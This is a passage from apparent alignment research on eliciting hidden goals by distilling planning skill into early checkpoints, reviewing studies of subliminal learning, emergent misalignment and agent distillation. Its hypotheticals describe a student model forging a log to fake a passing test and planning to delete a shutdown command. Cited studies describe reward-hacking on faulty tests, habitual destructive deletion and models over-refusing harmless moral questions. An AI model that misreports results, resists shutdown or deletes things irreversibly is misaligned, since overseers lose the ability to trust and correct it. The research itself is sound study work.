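RL then made the searches broader but hardly any deeper. The models considered more candidate moves and chose better among them, but still struggled with lines of more than five moves. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes made the model more likely to choose a correct move it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some of the wrong moves the model already favoured. A student in the ticket scenario might likewise get better at listing possible next steps but not at predicting their results.

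### Whether the maths results carry over to agent work

An agent's actions affect the later steps of its task, unlike a single answer to a maths problem. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a three-step task in 86% of runs but a fifty-step task in only 8%. Imitation makes this worse, because a student trained on a teacher's records learns from situations the teacher reached but then has to act in situations caused by its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this "exposure bias" compounds over long tasks. Its remedy is to let the student act and have the teacher grade each token, as in the second of the two distillation losses.

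The teacher's probabilities can also help with shorter reasoning. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes teaching reasoning to a pretrained checkpoint with 3 billion weights. Plain imitation produced a brittle, wordy model that often repeated itself and sometimes never stopped writing. Training it on a teacher's token probabilities reduced the wordiness and made later RL more stable.

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested agent distillation on weak students. The smaller student, Qwen3-4B, had already been post-trained and reasoned well on single questions, but it was poor at long tasks. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps for a user, it completed 7% of tasks before training on 270 records of a stronger model's reasoning and actions, and 29% after. On SWE-bench Verified, the same kind of training raised its success rate only from 2.7% to 3.9%. A student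 with 32 billion weights went from 5.8% to 21.1% on the same benchmark, so the smaller model's size was probably part of the problem.

The small student learned more when Kopiczko and colleagues replaced the teacher's full reasoning with a one- or two-sentence summary of the thinking behind each action. It then solved 35% of AppWorld tasks and 15% of the SWE-bench problems. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, and a larger set of records for SWE-bench, it reached 48% and 28%. That is a large improvement for a weak model, but the teacher scored 89% and 88%.

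Consistency improved much less than the average success rate. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, and an agent gets credit for a scenario only if it completes every task in it. The student that solved 29% of tasks after training on the full reasoning records completed under 8% of scenarios. This is worrying for a test of goals, which has to observe the same goal across changes of wording and circumstance. A student that can handle only one version of a task will look as if it has no stable goal.

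Kopiczko and colleagues also limited side effects by penalising the student during training for departing from its original token probabilities on chat, maths and instruction-following text. For the student trained on full reasoning, this cut the drift on such text, measured as KL divergence, from 0.042 to 0.003 nats per token, with no loss of agent skill. When they applied the penalty to AppWorld text instead, the student learned almost nothing. The penalty preserves only the behaviour that the chosen text exercises, so it might miss a preference for finishing tickets that doesn't show in a chat about something else.

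A weaker agent can be a better teacher. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected 8,100 successful records from each of four teachers on the same command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest agent, scoring 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest, scoring 39.3%. But students trained on DeepSeek's records did better than those trained on Claude's. A student with 8 billion weights reached 10.5% with DeepSeek's records and 5.6% with Claude's, and one with 32 billion reached 20.6% and 15.5%.

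DeepSeek tended to inspect files before changing them and to check the result afterwards, while Claude finished in about half as many turns. To test whether the checking mattered, Yang and colleagues left the inspection turns out of the training loss, and the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Training on the longest successful records for a task worked slightly worse than training on the shortest, so length alone did not help. These findings suit the proposed test, where there are separate reasons to prefer an older teacher that shows its work.

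Weak students also seem to need successful attempts to learn from. When trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts, the student with 32 billion weights still reached 16.1%, but the one with 8 billion reached only 3.5%. A pretraining checkpoint would probably be even worse at learning the good habits in a failed attempt.

All the students in these two agent studies had finished pretraining, and those in the *CoT-Proxy* experiments had also finished post-training. The AliceAI checkpoint, which had not yet seen tool-use data, learned agent work less well than the model it was compared with. The maths results make it plausible that a checkpoint from partway through pretraining can learn short chains of reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence that it can learn a plan with dozens of steps. The earliest checkpoint that can learn long plans probably comes from late in pretraining or after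 midtraining, and a checkpoint that late offers less protection against unwritten reasoning.

### When a student copies only the form of planning

On SWE-bench, the smaller student picked up the teacher's persistence but not much of its skill. After training on the teacher's full reasoning, it took an average of 63 turns per problem instead of 10 and solved almost no additional problems. On AppWorld, a student trained the same way also copied the teacher's manner, beginning 85% of its early reasoning with the teacher's stock opening, "The user wants".

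Li and colleagues had produced the same effect on purpose. They deleted two thirds of the reasoning steps from their training examples and trained the 32-billion-weight student on the rest. It wrote nine times as much as the original model and used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often. Training lowered its average maths score from 56.7% to 53.5%. When they shuffled the steps instead, over 92% of the student's answers began with a word that signals reconsideration.

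A student like this, given the failed support ticket, might write that it must find out which log the ticket system reads, open several files, reopen one, and eventually report that the test failed. An evaluator could then record a false "no goal" result, taking the long deliberation and honest report as evidence that the student could have forged the log but didn't want to. The student may in fact strongly prefer finishing tasks to telling the truth, and have been unable to find the log.

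To guard against this mistake, the evaluator runs a competence check, a task that requires the same steps in the same environment but openly asks for the outcome. In the corrected-log task, the ticket system's log wrongly records a failure for a test that has since passed, and the user asks the student to fix the entry and close the ticket. If the student can't do this when asked, its failure to forge a log is almost no evidence about its preferences.

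One success is not enough to pass. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, define an agent's competence as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

$$\text{Comp}(A; P, E, B) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim P}\left[u(q, \tau)\right].$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $P$ is the range of tasks from which a task $q$ is drawn, $E$ is the environment, and $B$ is the budget of turns or tokens. The record of a run is $\tau$, and $u$ is its score, for example 1 if the agent closes the ticket correctly and 0 otherwise. The agent includes the software that runs its tool calls, because changing that software can change behaviour even when the model stays the same. The check and the goal test should therefore use the same software and budget.

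The score strongly affects whether 20 runs would reveal a preference for finishing tasks. Suppose the student has this preference and it leads the student to attempt the forgery in half of its runs. Suppose also that the student succeeds at forging as often as it succeeds at the corrected-log task. If that is 4% of the time, about what the weak student managed on SWE-bench, it forges the log in 2% of runs. The chance of seeing no forgery in 20 runs is then 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so even a student with the preference would probably produce a clean result. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the chance falls to 0.6²⁰, less than 1 in 27,000. The evaluator does not know how often the preference would lead to an attempt, and a weaker preference would take more runs to detect. Counting failed attempts as well as completed forgeries would also help, provided the student can think of the plan.

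The check has to cover the whole task. Qu's models performed each operation almost perfectly but could not combine them, so a student might pass separate tests of searching, editing and submitting and still fail to complete the ticket. Separate tests can also miss an operation that a model can use within a full task. Some of Qu's models were trained on F by itself but on G only in mixed examples. They used G correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

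If the student fails, the evaluator can find out where it gets stuck by supplying the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often the student completes the rest, as Qu suggests. A student that closes the corrected-log ticket in 5% of runs unaided, but in 80% once it knows which log to edit, needs more training in finding things. The evaluator should give this help only on the legitimate task, because supplying the first steps of a forgery would suggest the forgery to the student.

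A student trained from a raw pretraining checkpoint may also fail because it does not treat the request as an instruction. Including a few completed tickets in the prompt could help, as worked examples did in the maths tests, as long as none involves dishonestly altering a log. The evaluator should also run the check on the untouched checkpoint. If it passes, it can already carry out the plan, so the evaluator can observe it without distillation.

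Passing the check makes a student's honest report more informative, but it does much less to explain a forgery, because a student that forges the log has shown it can do so, whatever its average score. It may have wanted the ticket closed before the distillation, or it may have picked up that preference from the teacher's records or from the reasoning training itself.

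## Telling a revealed goal from one that training created or copied

When a student that has learned to plan forges a pass on the ticket, there are four ways to read the goal behind it.

The *revealed* reading is that the checkpoint already favoured finishing tasks over telling the truth, and learning to plan let it act on that preference. The *created* reading is that fine-tuning produced the preference. A model trained on thousands of records that end in a completed task might learn to treat an open ticket as the worst outcome, even if neither the checkpoint nor the teacher cared much about open tickets. The *copied* reading is that the student imitates something the teacher visibly did, such as taking shortcuts to get a task accepted. The *character* reading is that the prompt suggests a role and the student writes what someone in that role would do. A prompt about a company that fires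 people for open tickets may lead the student to write as a desperate employee, and another prompt would lead it to write as someone else.

Only a revealed goal shows what the checkpoint itself favoured. Goals from other sources can still be worth knowing about, because developers use similar data, teachers and prompts for real products. A goal may also have several sources at once. For instance, a teacher's shortcuts may strengthen a weak preference that the checkpoint already had.

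An experimenter can change one part of the set-up and see whether the goal changes with it:

| Reading | Different teacher | Lessons on a different subject | Different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | Goal stays | Goal stays | Goal stays if the same outcomes are at stake |
| Created | Goal stays if the new records resemble the old ones | Goal weakens or changes | Goal may appear only where the prompt resembles the lessons |
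| Copied | Goal follows the new teacher | Goal stays if the teacher behaves the same way there | Goal is strongest on tasks like the teacher's |
| Character | Goal stays | Goal stays | Goal changes with the role or the story |

These predictions hold only if each new student passes its own competence check. A student taught by a weaker planner may stop forging logs because it can't find them, which would look like evidence that the goal was copied. Replacing maths lessons with chemistry lessons also won't remove a created goal if worked solutions in any subject teach a model that tasks must end in success. The created goal would then look like a revealed one.

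### Goals that come from the training itself

Reasoning training can unintentionally change a lot of a model's behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models made by SFT on reasoning traces, distillation from a stronger reasoning model, or RL. The first two methods overlap, since both train a model to imitate written reasoning.

The table shows averages under neutral instructions. Toxicity is the average score, out of 100, that a classifier gave the models' continuations of about 1,200 provocative openings. Stereotyping is the share of answers that a judge model labeled prejudiced.

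| Models | Toxicity | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned baselines | 17.7 | 4.9% |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 41.9 | 4.5% |
| Distillation | 20.3 | 10.5% |
| RL | 31.4 | 14.4% |

A privacy test gave the models several people's personal details and three examples of an assistant refusing to disclose such details. The baselines still disclosed them in 22.4% of cases, the SFT models in 82.7% and the distilled models in 5.1%.

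If learning to reason only let these models act on dispositions they already had, the teaching method should matter much less than this. The results for the individual SFT models are even harder to reconcile with that explanation. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights had toxicity scores of 11.9, 32.6 and 27.4 before training, and 40.4, 41.2 and 44.3 afterwards. They started up to 21 points apart and ended within 4 points of each other, so the training largely erased their differences.

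The SFT models may have lost a skill rather than developed a preference for abuse. Even when instructed never to write anything toxic, they had an average score of 40.9. They also refused to answer 83% of simple, harmless moral questions, which the baselines almost never did. A student in this state would be useless for the proposed test, because an evaluator couldn't tell whether its behavior came from a preference or a malfunction.

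The distilled models' toxicity scores differed greatly from their baselines, but in opposite directions, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would think that distillation had little effect on the models' behaviour. The distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 15.7, against 32.6 for its baseline, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 23.3, against 11.9.

In two of the RL models with 1.5 billion weights, nearly all of the increase in toxicity was there before RL began. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR on mathematics and Agentica trained *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview* on programming, but both started from the same model, which DeepSeek had already distilled. That model scored 23.3, compared with 23.6 for DeepScaleR and 23.9 for DeepCoder. These scores give little support to the claim in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* that DeepCoder's raised toxicity is a sign that RL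 itself is responsible, whatever the subject. The right baseline for a student is the exact checkpoint it came from, rather than a similar model of the same size.

The point in training at which a tendency appears can also help show where it came from. In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful in unrelated situations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained one copy of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another copy on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

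Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure copy did significantly worse than the secure one. Two of the 12 models met this standard in both training runs, and three more met it in one run. In the models that became misaligned, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40.

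Completing a sentence takes no new skill, so a model that already leaned towards violent endings could have written them before the training began. The insecure-code training must have brought the tendency out, mostly after the model had learned the task. A test that needs planning is harder to interpret, because even a preference the student always had can't affect its behavior on the test until it can plan. But once the student's score on the competence check levels off, behavior that comes from a revealed goal should level off too. If the student keeps forging logs more often after that, training is probably adding to the preference.

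Misalignment can also appear early. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, on average after only about 39% of their progress on the task. The sentence openings test for something much closer to medical harm than to insecure code. Likewise, lessons about closing tickets might create a preference for closing tickets almost from the start, while maths lessons would probably take longer to create that preference, if they did at all.

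Models that had behaved better before the training also deteriorated more. Schreiber and Goldstein take this as a sign that the training eroded good behaviour instead of building something new, although they note that it may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. If they are right, "created" and "revealed" goals are harder to distinguish. A pre-RL checkpoint that has been through SFT may have learned good behaviour on top of older tendencies from pretraining, and reasoning training might remove that behaviour. A raw pretraining checkpoint has less of it to lose, which is one reason to prefer it as the student.

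### What a student copies from visible behaviour

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) is the most direct test of copying in agents. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, until it deleted things habitually. This teacher then wrote plans for 400 harmless tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model on the rest. They then gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, that it could handle either by deleting the item or by doing something reversible.

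The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across the three training runs, so a single student would have given an unreliable estimate.

The training format created part of this increase, independently of the teacher's preference for deletion. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Dang and colleagues also trained a control teacher on the deleting teacher's 150 tasks, with every deletion replaced by a reversible action, and its students reached 6.9%. Both control teachers, like the deleting one, wrote short plans that committed to an action at once. A student that learns to do this will sometimes commit to deleting something, even if its teacher didn't favour deletion.

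Dang and colleagues then gave the students several turns and tools for inspecting a file or reading a policy before acting. Students of the two control teachers chose destruction first in about 5% of trials, close to the original model's 3.2%. The deleting teacher's student still did so in 24.9%. A third of its episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher. The behaviour changed with the teacher, which suggests that the student learned it from the teacher rather than having it all along.

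The students acquired a default behavior for unclear situations. When a task explicitly forbade deletion, they deleted something in 0 to 3% of trials in all but one version of the experiment, where the rate was 14.1%. This is a weak goal if judged by whether it survives changes of wording and obstacles, but it could still do a lot of damage in a company's file system.

The filter had removed every mention of deletion, but a classifier that only counted words could still perfectly distinguish the remaining plans from those the original model wrote for the same tasks. The teacher's plans were 9 to 14 words long and used about one tool each, while the original model's were about 65 words long and used three or four. This difference in style can't explain the whole effect, because the control teachers wrote in the same style and their students behaved much better once they could investigate first.

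Filtering also changed which tasks were left. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers'. In one run, only 22 of the 60 task prompts were left. The student might have learned something from what was missing, which nobody could detect by checking individual plans. But when Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter kept most of the plans and the students still learned the habit, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for students to learn it.

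On the harmless tasks, the deleting teacher chose slightly milder actions than the reversible one, so a student that copied those choices, the most obvious thing to copy, should have become more cautious. Imitating them therefore does not explain how the student picked up the deleting habit, and Dang and colleagues could not identify what does. Some of it may be subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that has no visible connection with it.

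Training examples can also teach a student bad behavior when every visible outcome is good, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with one incorrect test, which a program could pass only by cheating, for example by treating the test's input as a special case. When a system prompt urged the model to pass the tests regardless, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, removed the system prompt, and trained the model on the remaining 146 examples. It then cheated more on new problems than it had before training. Training it on honest solutions with the system prompt left in reduced cheating.

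The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one trace, it considered working around the incorrect tests and then set out to write the correct program first. Training rewarded this reasoning along with the honest program at the end.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples to test whether the effect depended on GPT-4o-mini learning from its own outputs. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both cheated often before training. Still, every model cheated more than it did after training with the system prompt left in, so hidden signals that work only between copies of the same model can't fully explain the effect.

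Training on the same examples strengthened the preference in one model and weakened it in two others, which makes sense if all three were learning to behave like the model in the examples. It is hard to see why training that only revealed a preference would weaken it.

The experiment covered only one kind of programming task. It also did not include training on the answers without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the traces caused the result. Still, the ticket test could have a similar problem. A teacher might consider editing the log in its written reasoning, then decide against it and report the failure. A filter for forged logs would keep all such records, and the student might still learn from them to consider editing the log.

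### When the prompt suggests a character

Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and a prompt can make a model sound like one of them. Researchers can check for this by changing the prompt and seeing whether the goal disappears, though *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that check.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned under normal conditions, but 22.3% were when a system prompt told it to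 format its answers as Python strings.

In these experiments, the lessons taught the behaviour and the prompt triggered it. So if an evaluator rewrites the ticket as a friendly chat and the forgeries stop, that does not prove that the student was only playing a role. It may have learned from the agent records to forge logs wherever it sees tool calls and file names. The evaluator can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Removing the company that fires people, while keeping the tools and files, tests whether the student is playing a role. Changing the format of the tools, while keeping the company, tests whether the student learned to associate forgery with the format used in the lessons.

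Dubiński and colleagues also found a case in which reasoning traces improved the outcome. They had Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions with deliberate falsehoods, under a system prompt that presented this as a kind of game. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the false answers with the same system prompt. When they later asked DeepSeek unrelated questions under that prompt, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned.

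For a second dataset, Qwen reasoned before each false answer. Training on the full traces and answers reduced DeepSeek's misalignment to 3.1%, and training on the same answers without the reasoning reduced it to 6.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the student seeing the traces. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the traces helped because they gave an innocent reason for each falsehood, namely that the user wanted a wrong answer, which made the student less likely to learn to lie in general.

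This fits with the programming experiment, where the traces contained an intention to pass the tests but the researchers had removed the instruction that explained it. In the trivia experiment, the traces and the prompt both supplied an explanation. Removing all reasoning from a teacher's traces would therefore be a crude precaution that also throws away much of what the student needs to learn. It seems more useful to check what reasons the teacher gives for its actions and whether they still make sense under the prompt the student sees.

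### A student that learns only maths and then resists shutdown

Suppose researchers train a checkpoint from late in pretraining only on a stronger model's solutions to maths problems, then give it a support ticket to close. A message in the files mentions that an operator will shut the assistant down in ten minutes and install a replacement. Before this training, the checkpoint didn't react to such messages. The trained checkpoint reasons that it can't close the ticket once it is shut down, finds the scheduled shutdown command, and plans to delete it.

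Because maths problems contain nothing about shutdown, the lessons may have revealed a wish to keep running. They may instead have revealed a wish to close the ticket, with staying on only a means to that end. The researchers could tell the student that the replacement will finish the ticket. If it then leaves the command alone, it was not pursuing survival for its own sake.

Training on maths can change behaviour that has nothing to do with maths, which makes it more plausible that training created the goal. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on grade-school maths with worked reasoning. The share of harmful requests the models went along with rose by about 5 percentage points on average. In a control experiment, the models trained on the same kind of questions but only had to copy out earlier text, and their behaviour barely changed.

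The style of reasoning in the training data made a large difference to how often the model gave harmful answers. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite maths solutions so that the reasoning took shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess instead of checking it. After training on these, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers rose by 22 points. After training on solutions rewritten to remove such habits, it fell by 6 points. Both sets were about maths, so saying that the lessons contained only mathematics leaves out their reasoning style.

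Some of the effect appears without training. When Yan and colleagues switched on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode without changing its weights, its rate of harmful answers rose from 15% to 23%. This is close to the revealed reading, since the same model behaved differently once it reasoned at length. But all of these results measure compliance with harmful requests. They make it plausible that training on maths could weaken a model's restraint about interfering with an operator, but they do not show that it can give the model a reason to interfere.

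Maths training can also cause misalignment if the solutions are wrong. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), models trained on mildly wrong solutions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with over 60% for models trained on the most clearly wrong solutions. The effect was larger when the model still believed more strongly that the answer it was learning was false. An early checkpoint may not recognise many of its teacher's mistakes, so it might be less affected than a model that does. The researchers can avoid this risk by removing incorrect solutions.

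The student can't have imitated the teacher's resistance to shutdown, because the solutions never showed any. But it could have imitated the teacher's persistence. If the teacher tries one method after another until it solves the problem, the student may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle to reaching the answer. Training a student on solutions from a teacher that admits when it is stuck would test this. The teacher might also resist shutdown itself and pass that on through solutions that show no sign of it, so at least one teacher in the comparison should be a model that accepts being switched off.

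The checkpoint may be playing a character. It was probably trained on many stories in which a machine learns that it will be shut down and fights back, and before the maths training it may have been too incoherent to play that part. To test this, the researchers could describe the same event as a routine change of software version, with no operator and no threat. If the checkpoint stops interfering, it may have been acting out the story, or it may not have inferred that the change would switch it off. Asking it what the message means for the ticket would help to distinguish these explanations.

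So the original observation excludes little beyond direct imitation of a teacher avoiding shutdown. If the researchers have removed every wrong solution and still get the same result with a teacher that accepts shutdown and with the plainer message, the student is unlikely to be playing a character or to have inherited a trait from the first teacher. It may still have wanted to keep running, or to finish its work, before the lessons began. Or the lessons may have taught it never to leave a problem unfinished, since both teachers' solutions end with an answer. Lessons on another subject would not settle this if they also consisted of completed solutions. Testing the untouched checkpoint might, if the researchers can find a choice between stopping and finishing that is simple enough to make without a plan.

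## How a teacher's traits pass through data that never mentions them

A teacher that resists shutdown might make its student resist shutdown too, even if the student is trained only on the teacher's correct solutions to maths problems. Most of the evidence for this effect, called subliminal learning, concerns much simpler traits, such as a preference for owls.

### Owls, numbers and maths solutions

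Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a GPT model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw away any answer that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named the owl much more often than before, although its training data contained no text about owls.

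GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the version published in *Nature*. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the effect. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made students produce harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

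In the experiment closest to the proposed test, a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only the traces that reached the right answer and contained no misaligned reasoning. Students trained on these traces gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the traces teach only maths, even after checking every solution.

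A filter might have missed signs of the trait in the reasoning traces, which contain ordinary language, but this seems less likely for the numbers. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the hidden trait in their datasets and also read many examples themselves, but neither method reliably detected it.

The effect seemed to depend on which teacher and student were paired. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because both came from the same checkpoint. If so, a trait can pass between models that share a starting point but were then trained differently, as is the case for an early checkpoint and a teacher from the same lineage.

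### Why one step of imitation can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues prove that when a student shares its teacher's starting weights, one sufficiently small step of imitation moves it towards the teacher, whatever text it imitates. The proof is short if the loss is the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

Let $\theta_0$ be the student's weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's, where $\Delta$ is small. Let $f(\theta)$ be a list of the model's outputs on all the training prompts. The loss is

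$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\theta)-f(\theta_0+\Delta)\rVert^2.$$

Let $J$ be the matrix that gives how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, measured at $\theta_0$. Because $\Delta$ is small, $f(\theta_0+\Delta)\approx f(\theta_0)+J\Delta$. The gradient of the loss at $\theta_0$ is then about $-J^\top J\Delta$, and a step against it with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

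$$\delta=\eta J^\top J\Delta.$$

The inner product of two changes is negative only if they point partly in opposite directions. Here it is

$$\Delta^\top\delta=\eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0,$$

since a squared length can't be negative.

The argument doesn't depend on what the trait is, but the trait can pass to the student if it is what made the teacher different. Suppose the teacher got $\Delta$ from one small step of size $\varepsilon$ on a loss $T$ that is lower when the model likes owls more. Then $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla T$, and the student's step changes $T$ by about $\nabla T^\top\delta=-(\eta/\varepsilon)\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$. This change is never positive, so the student's liking for owls increases or stays the same, even though it was trained on numbers.

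A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its answer to a maths problem is $a+b$, and its preference for finishing tasks is $b$ alone. The teacher is a copy in which $b$ is 0.1 higher, so its maths answer is also 0.1 higher. Training the student on that answer with $\eta=0.5$ raises both of its weights by 0.05, because its maths answer depends on them equally. The student now gives exactly the teacher's maths answer and has half of the teacher's extra preference for finishing tasks.

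If the maths answer depended only on $a$, then $J\Delta$ would be zero and nothing would pass to the student, which the proof allows. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested something close to this in small networks that classified both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A teacher was trained to confuse trousers with sandals, and a student was then trained to match the teacher's outputs on digits only. In a narrow network of the standard kind, the student showed 41% as much confusion as its teacher. In a convolutional network, which processes images patch by patch, it showed almost none.

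The proof also covers only the first training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines later steps in a digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

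The imitation steps were almost at right angles to the steps that would have taught the student digits directly. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. But it was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

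### When the teacher is a much later checkpoint

In the proposed test, the teacher may be a later version of the student, pretrained on hundreds of billions more tokens and then fine-tuned and trained with RL. Their weights then differ too much for the outputs to change in proportion to the weights, so $J\Delta$ is a poor estimate of how the two models' outputs differ.

When Zhang and Chen moved their digit teacher further from the shared starting point, the student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher had more to pass on, and then fell.

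The proof concerns the whole difference between the models, and a later teacher has learned many things besides the trait. Suppose that in the toy model, later training also lowered the teacher's $a$ by 0.5. The teacher's maths answer is then 0.4 lower than the student's, so the student lowers both weights by 0.2. This moves the student towards the teacher overall, with an inner product of 0.08, but it lowers the student's preference for finishing tasks, which was already below the teacher's.

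So the proof doesn't establish whether a much later teacher will pass on a particular trait. A shared lineage is still a reason to worry because the same weights may keep serving similar functions in both models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a bias transfers only if the teacher and student share the internal structures that connect it to its effects on the output, because training has to work back from those effects to the same bias. A descendant could keep much of this structure long after its weights have diverged from the student's.

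The risk is presumably greatest when the teacher is a close descendant of the student. If researchers distil RL-learned skills back into the pre-RL checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues did, the teacher differs from the student only by the RL. Any disposition the RL created is then part of a relatively small $\Delta$, the case the proof comes closest to covering.

### What happens when the models share less

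Tang and colleagues tested how much a teacher and student need to have in common, mostly using versions of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They trained teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, had them write number lists, and trained students on 10,000 of the lists. Control students learned from the untrained model's numbers.

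The table shows what share of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students, in percentage points. If the teacher's preference had no effect, the share would be below 6% in every row at least 95% of the time.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
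| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues first concluded. They passed between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo. The gains were usually much smaller than between copies of the same model, although a few unrelated Pythia pairs showed large gains, up to 61 points.

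The second row is the most relevant to models with a shared lineage. Those pairs began with identical weights, then trained for 143,000 steps on the same text in different orders. No small-change assumption could hold over that much training, yet these pairs passed on preferences more strongly than pairs that shared only the data order or nothing. The Pythia rows pool four animals in varying proportions, but the pattern holds for dogs alone, where the shares are 96%, 54%, 28% and 14%. In OLMo, a shared start gave no clear advantage unless the models had also trained on the same text, so the Pythia result may not generalize.

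It's worth checking a published lineage before relying on it. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements for three released Pythia models after discovering that the models, which were supposed to have different starting weights, had been trained from the same ones.

Starting from the same base model mattered less when the student wrote the text and the teacher graded it. Tang and colleagues gave the teacher a preference for bears through synthetic document fine-tuning, training it on invented documents that treat bears as everyone's favourite animal. The student then continued passages of ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token. The student picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in 13 of them its preference increased more than it did with a teacher made from its own base model.

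Traits pass to the student partly because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the text doesn't. Even when a passage never mentions bears, the teacher gives bear-related words a higher probability than an ordinary model would. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it between copies of the same model. In the ticket example, the report might read "failed" when the teacher gave "passed" almost as high a probability, and a student trained on those probabilities would learn from both.

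### Early students and late teachers

Tang and colleagues also paired 13 checkpoints from the second half of one Pythia model's pretraining, using each as both teacher and student, for 169 combinations. The teachers generated lists of numbers, and the students trained on them. This is the closest anyone has come to testing leakage in the arrangement the proposal needs.

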